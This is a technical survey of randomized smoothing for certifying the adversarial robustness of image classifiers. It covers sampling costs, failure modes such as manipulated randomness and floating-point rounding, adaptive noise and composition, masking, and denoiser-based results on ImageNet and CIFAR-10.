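*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives two standard algorithms. **Predict** returns only a label. It counts the votes from n runs and abstains if the top label's lead over the runner-up could be luck, meaning that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven with probability above α. At α = 0.001, a label needs at least 67 votes from 100 runs if the rest go to one rival, but 11 runs are enough if they all agree. Predict returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's with probability at most α.

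In the ImageNet experiment mentioned earlier, which used σ = 0.25, more draws mainly reduced the number of abstentions:

| Draws | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, but only 4 of those points became correct answers. A system that needs only labels therefore loses little by using 100 draws, which took 0.15 seconds per image.

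**Certify** returns a label and a radius:

1. Run the network on a small number of draws, such as 100, and pick the label with the most votes.
2. Run it on a new, much larger set of draws, such as 100,000, and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound p for the label's probability.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

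The separate draws in step 1 prevent a selection error. Suppose "stop sign" and "yield sign" each have a true probability of exactly one half. A bound at α = 0.001 would wrongly put each label above one half up to 0.1% of the time. An operator who picks the leader and computes the bound from the same votes could make either error, so the failure probability could double. With separate draws, a bad guess in step 1 does not raise the failure probability. The wrong label usually fails to reach one half in step 3, and the algorithm abstains.

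Certify assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one runner-up. Cohen and colleagues found that this is nearly true for most images. But under this assumption, an image with a score of 0.5 for one label and 0.1 for each of five others gets no certificate, although the exact formula gives it a radius of 0.64σ. Cullen and colleagues describe computing a separate upper bound for the runner-up instead, and Delattre and colleagues divide the classes into groups to get tighter bounds. The simpler two-stage procedure is still in use. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it to perceptual hashes, the fingerprints that online services use to recognize known images.

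### Why large radii take so many draws

The table shows the radius that Certify returns at α = 0.001 for an image on which 90% of the votes agree and for one on which all the votes agree.

| Draws | 90% of votes | All votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.11σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 1.23σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 1.26σ | 3.81σ |
| Exact score | 1.28σ | unlimited |

For the stop-sign image, 10,000 draws give most of the possible radius. The values in the last column grow slowly because even n unanimous votes only show that the top label's probability is at least α^(1/n). For 100,000 draws this bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 draws, which is the right order of magnitude, though their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million.

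This limit is also why graphs of certified accuracy suddenly drop to zero at some radius. Beyond that radius, no image can get a certificate from the chosen number of draws, however robust the classifier is.

### The cost, and ways to reduce it

Lecuyer and colleagues found that 300 draws were typically enough to certify a prediction at the small radii they considered. This took 0.42 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, 42 times as long as a single run. A prediction without a certificate needed about 25 draws and took three times as long as a single run. More draws are needed when the top label has a smaller lead, because the margin of error must be smaller.

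With 100,000 draws, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2019-era graphics card. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken more than 1,500 hours, so they certified 500. Certification is still slow on newer hardware, partly because networks have grown. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image for standard smoothing of a vision transformer.

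An operator who only needs to know whether an image reaches a given radius can save draws by stopping early, often after a few hundred. But repeating an ordinary test after every batch is not valid, because each test adds its own chance of error. Ten tests at 0.1% could have a total failure probability of up to 1%. For the same reason, an operator whose test fails after 100,000 draws cannot draw more and test again at the same level.

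Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously after every draw with a chosen probability. In one version, the operator updates the bound only when the number of draws reaches a power of two, 2^k, and gives that update a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most α, however long the sampling continues.

Another version uses an imaginary gambler who bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if the label's true probability were p. If p is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000. If the money does grow that much, the operator can rule out p with a failure probability of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, testing a radius of 0.5 took 531 draws on average with this method, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

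Fixed budgets can also be smaller than 100,000 draws. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives approximate formulas for how the certified radius and accuracy change with the number of draws, which an operator can use to choose a budget in advance.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated runs by training a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. The method then uses calibration images to measure how much this network overestimates the top score, and subtracts an allowance from its later predictions. One run replaced 10,000 draws, and the share of images that were correct with a positive certified radius fell by at most 0.84 percentage points on four datasets. The computation saved made up for the extra training after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

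However, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The main comparison permits a failure probability of 25% for all methods, although Park and colleagues also test stricter levels for theirs. More importantly, the allowance is valid only for new images that resemble the calibration images. An attacker can search for images on which the second network overestimates the score by more than the allowance.

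Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with an approximation that treats most of the network as linear near the image. This cuts the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. Their own figures are evidence against their description of the result as a formal guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and networks trained without noise, actual noisy runs confirmed a majority for the correct label on 8.4% of images, whereas the approximation reported one on 85.4%. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximation, but not the error of the approximation itself. The method therefore suits quick estimates better than certificates.

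### δ and the failure probability

The estimate's failure probability is the chance that the random draws put a confidence bound on the wrong side of the true score. It is unrelated to δ, which the robustness condition already accounts for, although both can be 0.05 in the same system.

More draws tighten the confidence bounds but do not reduce the effect of δ. With Gaussian noise and δ = 0.05, exact scores of 0.9 and 0.1 meet the robustness condition for ε up to 0.98. With 300 draws, the bounds are 0.8 and 0.2, which meet the condition only for ε up to 0.60. Millions of draws would raise this limit close to 0.98 but not above it.

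The failure probability applies separately to each image. At 0.1%, certifying 10,000 images produces at most ten false certificates on average. The effect on reported certified accuracy is small, and Cohen and colleagues give a formula to correct for it. For example, a measured 49% on 500 images implies a true certified accuracy of at least 48.2%, with 99% confidence.

### The average is not a private output

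The average of many noisy runs does not satisfy PixelDP with the same parameters as a single run. The post-processing property does not cover the average, because every run uses the image again. Under basic composition, 300 runs with ε = 1 have a total ε of 300. If the noise is in the pixels, someone who saw all 300 noisy copies could average them and reduce the noise by a factor of about 17, weakening the sender's privacy.

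Running the model repeatedly does not weaken its robustness. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that the certificate depends only on the privacy guarantee for a single run. The repeated runs are used to estimate the expected scores, and adding more makes the estimate more precise without changing the expected scores themselves.

### Failures in practice

Repeated submissions give an attacker more chances to benefit from an unlucky estimate. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The operator can limit repeated queries and store the answer for each image, but an attacker can get around the stored answer by changing the image slightly. Lowering the failure probability is more reliable. With Hoeffding's inequality and a single bound, going from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number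 of draws needed for the same margin.

**Predictable or manipulated randomness** invalidates the calculation, which assumes independent noise from the stated distribution. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows that an attacker who can influence the random number generator can defeat randomized smoothing by changing one bit in every 64. NIST's statistical tests did not detect this with their default settings. The operator should protect the generator and its seeds like any other security component, and test the noise that reaches the network. The network must also keep no memory between runs, because otherwise it could pass certification and then change its answers after, for example, a million calls.

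**Forced abstention** is possible even within the certified radius. After a perturbation of 1.2σ, the stop-sign image still scores at least 0.53 for "stop sign", so the smoothed classifier's label is unchanged. But at a score of 0.53, 100 draws will rarely produce the 67 votes that Predict requires. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead. For this image, "stop sign" keeps a score of at least 0.75 up to 0.61σ, and 100 draws then give an answer about 97% of the time.

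An attacker can also plant a backdoor during training that makes a certified system abstain whenever a trigger appears, as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) demonstrates. The paper recommends guarantees on how often anyone can force a system to abstain. A system that hands uncertain images to a person also needs enough staff to handle a sudden increase in abstentions.

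Floating-point rounding can make a certificate false even when the sampling is correct. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding noise to a pixel can produce only certain values, which depend partly on the original pixel. The final digits can therefore reveal which image the noise was added to. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a simple classifier that uses these digits. Standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around one input, although an input 0.82 away had a different label.

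The effect is small for one pixel but accumulates over an image. Voráček and Hein found pairs of nearby pixel values for which a noisy version of one had at most a 99% chance of also being a possible noisy version of the other. Across 1,536 entries, half of those in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance falls to at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. The two output distributions overlap heavily in theory but hardly at all on the computer, so the true privacy parameter δ is close to 1.

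The same problem arose earlier in data privacy. Mironov showed in 2012 that the lowest digits of standard Laplace noise can reveal the confidential value the noise is supposed to hide, and privacy libraries have since adopted safer ways of generating noise.

For images, the remedy can add almost no running time. Pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the operator can round the noisy image to whole numbers too. The noise then has a known list of possible values, and the program can draw from it using random integers instead of floating-point arithmetic. If the operator reuses one set of noise draws for all images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Each certificate remains valid, but failures on different images are no longer independent. Making new draws for every image raises the time in this implementation to 31.7 seconds.

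Certified accuracy on ordinary networks was almost identical with and without the correction, so rounding probably has little effect on honestly trained models. The danger is greater when a developer has a reason to cheat. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company that knew the test images in advance could use such a classifier to pass a robustness inspection.

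## Predictors that look at the input more than once

The certificates so far assume that each run of the predictor reads the image once, with noise whose size the designer fixed in advance. The thousands of runs in the previous section satisfy this assumption because they only estimate an average over single reads. But a predictor might read the image and then choose how much noise to add, which pixels to hide or how to continue removing noise. Its later steps read the original image again, so they are not post-processing, and a certificate for one noisy read does not cover them.

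### Choosing the noise for each image

No single σ suits every image and every attack. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested a classifier on CIFAR-10 that removes the noise with a diffusion model. At σ = 0.25, it was correct on 86.6% of images but certified none at a 2-norm radius of 1. At σ = 1, it was correct on 48.0% but certified 19.3% at that radius.

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) searches for the σ that gives each test image the largest radius, then uses that σ in the usual formula. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) prove that the resulting radius can be wrong, using a counterexample whose input has only two numbers. Suppose the network returns "yield sign" within a distance of 1 from the origin and "stop sign" everywhere else.

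At the point (50, 0), a larger σ always gives a larger radius, so the search keeps increasing σ. If it stops at σ = 20, "stop sign" has a score of 0.99995 and the formula gives a radius of about 77. The origin is 50 away, which is within that radius. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 moves to smaller values, and the label is "yield sign" with a score above 0.999.

The radius of 77 would be correct for a classifier that used σ = 20 everywhere. That classifier also returns "stop sign" at the origin, because only about one noisy copy in 800 lands within a distance of 1 of the origin. The formula requires the same noise at both inputs, but here the noise differs between them.

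For images, even a small difference in σ is a problem. A noise vector with n entries has a length close to σ√n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, the length is about 27.7 ± 0.35 when σ = 0.5 and 24.9 ± 0.32 when σ = 0.45. A network that responds to this length could return "stop sign" for one σ and "yield sign" for the other, even if the two images were almost identical.

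Súkeník and colleagues calculated how similar the two values of σ have to be. If the larger σ is used at the image to be certified, and the ratio of the smaller σ to the larger is below the number in the table, no certificate based on the score can cover the other image, however close it is.

| Top score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

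For a CIFAR-10 image with a top score of 0.999, a constant σ of 0.5 gives a radius of 1.55. With a variable σ, even a radius of 1 requires every image within that distance to have a σ of at least about 0.477. In practice, the values have to be even closer than this minimum requires.

Súkeník and colleagues also built a valid method in which σ changes by only about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. It uses more noise for images that are far from their nearest neighbours in the training set. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST it did better than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because some images got radii beyond the usual sampling limit. At σ = 0.5 it was generally worse.

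A later version of *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* tries to repair the original method by keeping a memory of each image and its certified region, and adjusting later results so that regions with different labels never overlap. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, no such overlap occurred even before the adjustment. Súkeník and colleagues consider this weak evidence because test images are very far apart. They estimate that all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could be given a radius of 4 or 5 without any overlap. The memory also makes predictions depend on the order in which images arrive, so two phones with the same classifier could label the same picture differently.

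Sun and colleagues found a sound solution that needs no memory, which is to certify the choice of σ as well as the label. A smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with a certified radius within which that choice stays the same. A second smoothed classifier then uses the chosen σ to predict the label, with its own certified radius. The choice of σ is constant within the smaller of the two radii, so the usual formula applies there. The proof has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at different radii.

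| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The adaptive classifier works over the whole range. But a fixed σ of 0.5 is slightly better at every radius in the table except the last, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the network only for the adaptive version. A developer who knows roughly how large the attacks will be may therefore gain little from the adaptive version. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

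### Adding up several looks

Certifying the choice works when there are only a few options, but a mask with a separate value for every pixel would almost never come out exactly the same twice. **Composition**, a more general tool from differential privacy, gives the total privacy loss of several steps that use the same input.

For Gaussian differential privacy, Dong and colleagues prove that two steps with parameters μ₁ and μ₂ together have

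μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²)

The second step may depend on the noisy output of the first in any way, provided that the second step's parameter never exceeds μ₂. The squares come from the variance of a log-ratio. For one Gaussian look, the log-ratio of the output's densities under two neighbouring images has a normal distribution with variance μ². For two looks, the densities multiply, so the log-ratios add. Their variances also add because each look has fresh noise.

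A look with noise σᵢ in the pixels has μᵢ = r/σᵢ for a perturbation of 2-norm r. Lyu and colleagues combine this with the certificate for a single look to get

certified radius = (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) / (2 · √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²))

where p₁ and p₂ are the top two scores of the complete predictor. Several looks therefore cost the same as one look with variance 1/Σ(1/σᵢ²). That is also the variance left after averaging k separate noisy copies with the best weights, so letting later looks depend on earlier ones costs nothing extra.

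If a designer wants a total σ of 0.5, the terms 1/σᵢ² must add up to 4. A first look at σ₁ = 1 uses 1 of the 4, leaving 3 for a second look at σ₂ = 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the complete predictor gives the stop-sign image scores of 0.9 and 0.1, its certified radius is 0.64. Counting only the second look would give a radius of 0.74, which the guarantee does not support. Adding μ₁ and μ₂ without squaring them would be valid but would give a radius of only 0.47.

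The formula also explains why the search for σ fails. Choosing σ from the clean image counts as a look with σ₁ = 0, which makes 1/σ₁² infinite and the certified radius zero. If the predictor instead chooses σ from a noisy copy, 1/σ₁² is finite and the certificate can account for it.

Ordinary (ε,δ) guarantees also compose, but less precisely. Dong and colleagues point out that no single (ε,δ) pair can exactly describe the combination of several such steps.

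### Masking irrelevant pixels

Lyu and colleagues used composition to build **Adaptive Randomized Smoothing**, which hides the parts of an image that do not matter for the label. It works as follows:

1. Add noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the image.
2. Use a network to turn this noisy copy into a mask w, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
3. Multiply the original image by the mask and add new noise.
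4. Average the two noisy copies, with weights that minimize the remaining noise, and classify the result.

Masking reduces the noise needed against ∞-norm attacks. Suppose the image has d entries and an attacker can move each of them by up to r. The whole image can then move by a 2-norm of r√d. In the masked image, entry i can move by at most wᵢ · r, so the total movement is at most r‖w‖₂. Noise with a standard deviation of σ₂ · ‖w‖₂/√d is therefore enough to give the second look

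μ₂ = r‖w‖₂ / (σ₂‖w‖₂/√d) = r√d/σ₂

The mask cancels out, so the designer knows μ₂ before seeing any image. If the mask keeps a ninth of the pixels, the noise in the second look falls to a third. Splitting a total σ of 0.5 equally gives each look a σ of 0.71, but the second then needs noise of only 0.24. The visible pixels get this lower noise, which makes them easier to classify.

The same mask gives no advantage against 2-norm attacks. An attacker who can change the image by r in the 2-norm can make the entire change on visible pixels, so the masked image still changes by r. In the ∞-norm, each pixel has its own limit, so the attacker cannot transfer the change from hidden pixels to visible ones.

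To test the method, Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger background images. The backgrounds add pixels but no information about the label. The table shows accuracy on unattacked images at σ = 1, averaged over three training runs.

| Image width in pixels | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | Slowly varying σ | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0% | 47.3% | 44.6% | 49.3% |
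| 48 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 34.1% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 26.5% | 50.4% |
| 96 | 33.8% | 36.9% | 10.4% | 56.3% |

The fourth column is Súkeník and colleagues' method. At a width of 96, the adaptive mask was also 15 percentage points ahead of the best competitor, a method that learns the shape of the noise during training. The comparison used only 200 test images, so the difference of about one point at a width of 32 means little, but the gap at 96 is far too large to be chance.

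The benchmark was designed to suit masks. A more natural test used photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA dataset, cropped so that the mouth could be almost anywhere. The task was to decide whether the mouth was slightly open. At σ = 0.5, accuracy without attack rose from 91.0% with ordinary smoothing to 94.3%. Certified accuracy at an ∞-norm radius of 0.004, about one step on the scale from 0 to 255, rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. A fixed mask hardly helped because the mouth's position varied.

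The gains were small on unmodified ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% at a radius of 0.001 with σ = 0.5, and from 21.7% to 23.1% at 0.005 with σ = 1. The object often fills much of an ImageNet photograph, which probably leaves less background to hide. The extra network roughly doubles the computation time, from 12 to 26 seconds per ordinary CIFAR-10 image.

### Guided denoising and privacy filters

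Masking looks at the input twice, and the designer knows the privacy parameter of each look in advance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to many looks, whose privacy parameters depend on the results of earlier looks.

Their method starts a diffusion model from pure noise. At every step, the model predicts a finished image, and the method moves this prediction a fraction s of the way towards the real input. It then mixes the result with the current noisy image and adds fresh noise. Each step uses the input again, and the fresh noise masks small changes to it, so the whole process is a sequence of Gaussian mechanisms. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues' method adds noise to the input once, and everything after that is post-processing.

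The diffusion model chooses the amount of fresh noise for each pixel from the current picture, so nobody can know the costs beforehand. A **privacy filter** solves this by enforcing a fixed total:

1. Set the budget to 1/σ², where σ is the total noise level for the certificate.
2. Before each step, calculate its cost from the earlier noisy outputs.
3. If the remaining budget covers the cost, take the step and subtract the cost. Otherwise, do not use the input.
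4. Compute the certificate from the full budget, even if some of it is left over.

With a total σ of 0.5, the budget is 4. A look at σ = 1 uses 1. If the predictor chooses σ = 0.8 for its next look, that uses 1.56 and leaves 1.44. Another look at 0.8 would exceed the budget, but one at 0.9 would fit because it uses 1.23. Filters for Gaussian steps lose nothing compared with fixing all the noise levels in advance, because the same sum of squares limits the total in both cases.

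Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested the method on 250 ImageNet photographs. The table shows certified accuracy at a radius of zero, the share of images for which sampling proved that the correct label had a majority. DensePure removes the noise from a single noisy copy over several steps. Both DensePure and the guided method classify five denoised versions and take the majority label.

| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
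|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, one denoising step | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided denoising, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

Guided denoising clearly beats the one-step method at σ = 1.5, but the evidence that it beats DensePure is weak, because it leads by only three images at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2. A drawback of guidance is that some of the detail it adds to the picture comes from the diffusion model instead of the input. Shpilevskiy and colleagues give the example of a blurry dog that turns into a detailed cat.

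The printed algorithm also contains an error. It sets the starting budget to 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1, but at σ = 2 the printed version allows twice the correct budget. The true noise level is then 1.41, so a certificate computed with σ = 2 overstates the radius by 41%. If the experiments used this version, the comparisons at σ = 1.5 and 2 unfairly favour the guided method.

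### Discarding noisy copies

A predictor can also return to the image to replace noisy copies it has rejected. For example, it might discard every copy on which the network's confidence is low, draw new ones and count votes only among those it keeps. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that certificates computed from these vote shares can be false.

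The Gaussian bound limits the probability of a fixed event, such as "the predictor keeps the copy and labels it a stop sign". A vote share is that probability divided by the probability of keeping a copy, which an attacker can also change. If a predictor keeps one copy in ten and labels nine tenths of those "stop sign", the vote share is 0.9 but the probability of the event is 0.09.

In one of their examples, the input is a single number and σ is 1. Suppose the predictor keeps noisy values below −1, which it labels "stop sign", and values above 1, which it labels "yield sign". For the input −0.1, these events have probabilities of 0.184 and 0.136, so "stop sign" gets 57.6% of the votes. Putting this share into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away. The two event probabilities give the correct answer:

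½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1

The ordinary formula is safe to use with vote shares if the set of copies that the predictor keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A predictor may therefore discard copies with pixel values outside 0 to 1. The two separate pieces in the example do not form a convex set, and the set of images on which a network is confident is not convex in general.

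Khilji and colleagues examined the published code of AuditVotes, a certification method that keeps only copies with a confidence above 0.9. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the code's calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.1% at a radius of 0.5. The valid calculation gave 32.0%, less than the 39.2% without any filter. For 12 of 128 images, they found a perturbation inside the supposedly certified radius that changed the label.

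Knowing the shape of the filter sometimes gives a larger valid radius than the event probabilities do. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set, a calculation based on Rényi divergence certified 892 correct predictions at a radius of 0.2 for one such filter, compared with 725 from the event probabilities. The classifier without a filter did better, with 948.

### Longer sequences

Cohen and colleagues' proof compares one Gaussian noise distribution around each of two images, with the same network applied to both. Composition extends the certificate to a sequence of decisions, even when the attacker also reacts to earlier steps.

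Khilji and colleagues applied it to a simulated robot that must reach a goal without breaking safety rules. At each step, a controller proposes movements with Gaussian noise, and a fixed program checks them. An attacker can shift the proposals after seeing everything that has happened so far. If the squares of these shifts, each divided by the noise variance, never add up to more than μ², the whole run satisfies the same bound as a single Gaussian look with parameter μ.

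The probability of avoiding a safety violation stayed above 0.56 for three controllers under a total shift of at most 0.02 over up to 500 steps. But only 59 to 107 of the 256 test runs in each setting reached the goal safely. Most of the runs that avoided a violation ran out of time before reaching the goal. The guarantee does not cover attacks on the robot's sensors.

The same approach can also cover training, as in the joint certificates from *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. Lyu and colleagues suggest using DP-SGD to analyse defences that run an optimization at prediction time. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to updates at prediction time, but it tests their robustness only by experiment, without a certificate.

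## Measured accuracy, certified radii and their limits

Lecuyer and colleagues built PixelDP networks for five image datasets and measured how much the noise reduces accuracy. Each network has ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 for perturbations of 2-norm up to L, so its noise has a standard deviation of 2.54 · L. The table shows accuracy on unattacked test images.

| Dataset | Labels | No noise | L = 0.03 | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 | L = 1.0 |
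|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.5% | – | 68.3% | 57.7% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78.6% | 73.4% | 62.4% | 44.3% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.5% | 93.3% | 87.0% | 70.9% | 44.3% |
| SVHN | 10 | 96.3% | 96.1% | 93.1% | 79.6% | 28.2% |
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 11% |

The paper's text gives 37.7% for CIFAR-10 at L = 1.0, apparently a figure taken from the ImageNet row by mistake. At L = 1.0 the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1, and the MNIST network does about as well as guessing.

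The ImageNet network with L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% for perturbations of 2-norm below 0.09. The one with L = 0.3 had 40% for perturbations up to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the network with L = 0.1 had the higher certified accuracy for perturbations up to about 0.14, and the one with L = 0.3 had the higher accuracy for larger perturbations.

Lecuyer and colleagues also attacked 1,000 test images per network with the Carlini–Wagner attack, averaging the gradient over 20 noise draws at every step so that the noise would not mask it. Perturbations of 2-norm 0.5 reduced the ordinary ImageNet network to 11% accuracy, while the PixelDP network with L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. At 1.5, the ordinary network's accuracy was 0% and the PixelDP network's was 30%. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP matched the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues up to a 2-norm of about 1.2. A stronger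 attack could lower all of these accuracies, but not the certified 59%.

In 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Its noise (σ = 0.25) and its accuracy without attack (67%) were almost the same as those of the PixelDP network with L = 0.1. Most of the difference in radius comes from how the two methods calculate it from the noise. With PixelDP's original robustness condition and the classical noise formula, even an image with a perfect score gets a radius of at most 0.57σ, or 0.14 at this noise level. PixelDP needed far more noise to reach a radius of 0.5, and Carlini and colleagues list its certified accuracy at that radius as 16%.

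Cohen and colleagues then tested how much the exact certificate underestimates robustness. They attacked correctly classified ImageNet images just outside the certified region, and found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of them and within twice the radius for 53%. For about half of the images, the certified radius is therefore at least half the true robust radius.

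### What a radius means in pixels

Within a 2-norm radius of r, an attacker can change k colour values by up to 255 · r/√k levels each, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At a radius of 1, the attacker can change one value by 255 levels, 100 values by 25 each, or 1,000 values by 8 each. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, the limit is 4.6 levels each. For the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), it is 0.66 of a level, which is too small to see.

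These radii are small, but attacks are small too. The two ImageNet attacks mentioned in the first section had 2-norms of about 0.5 and 1.

### Denoisers and current results

No certificate based on the same two scores can give a larger radius than Cohen and colleagues', so later progress has mostly come from networks that recognize noisy images better. The largest improvement came from putting a good denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, Salman and colleagues' custom denoiser gave a certified accuracy of 33%, and Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model gave 71.1%.

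Diffusion models train on images of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where a smaller α means a noisier image. To use one for smoothing, the operator picks the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √α before denoising it. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8.

Diffusion models seem to be good denoisers because they are trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 and measured an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the denoised images at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that noise level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

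*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* addresses the denoiser's remaining errors. The denoised image differs from the clean one by σ times the error in the estimated noise, so at high noise the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on images that were denoised after random noise was added. The 2025 method first adjusts the noise to make the denoised images harder to classify correctly, then trains the classifier on those images.

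The table compares Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network, Carlini and colleagues' denoiser (with fine-tuning on CIFAR-10), and the denoiser with training on hard cases. All radii are measured in the 2-norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and radius | Method | σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Draws | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Noise training, 2019 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 100,000 | 500 |
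| ImageNet, 0.5 | Denoiser, 2022 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Hard cases, 2025 | 0.5 | 79% | 74% | 10,000 | 100 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Noise training, 2019 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 100,000 | 500 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Denoiser, 2022 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Hard cases, 2025 | 0.5 | 79% | 64% | 10,000 | 100 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | Noise training, 2019 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% | 100,000 | 500 |
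| ImageNet, 3.0 | Denoiser, 2022 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | Hard cases, 2025 | 1.0 | 68% | 29% | 10,000 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Noise training, 2019 | 0.25 | 75% | 43% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Denoiser, 2022 | 0.25 | 91.2% | 65.5% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Hard cases, 2025 | 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% | 10,000 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Noise training, 2019 | 0.5 | 66% | 22% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
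| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Hard cases, 2025 | 0.5 | 75.2% | 46.6% | 10,000 | 500 |

The 2025 ImageNet figures are among the highest reported, but they were measured on only 100 images. If 74 of 100 are certified and correct, the true share could plausibly be from 64% to 82%, so the lead over 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 could be due to chance. The lead at a radius of 3 is too large to be chance, but part of it comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 22% in the same experiment.

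On CIFAR-10, the 2022 result at a radius of 0.5 is still the best in the table. Its classifier was also trained on a large outside set of photographs, but a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 63.8%, almost as high. At a radius of 1, *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports 40.3%.

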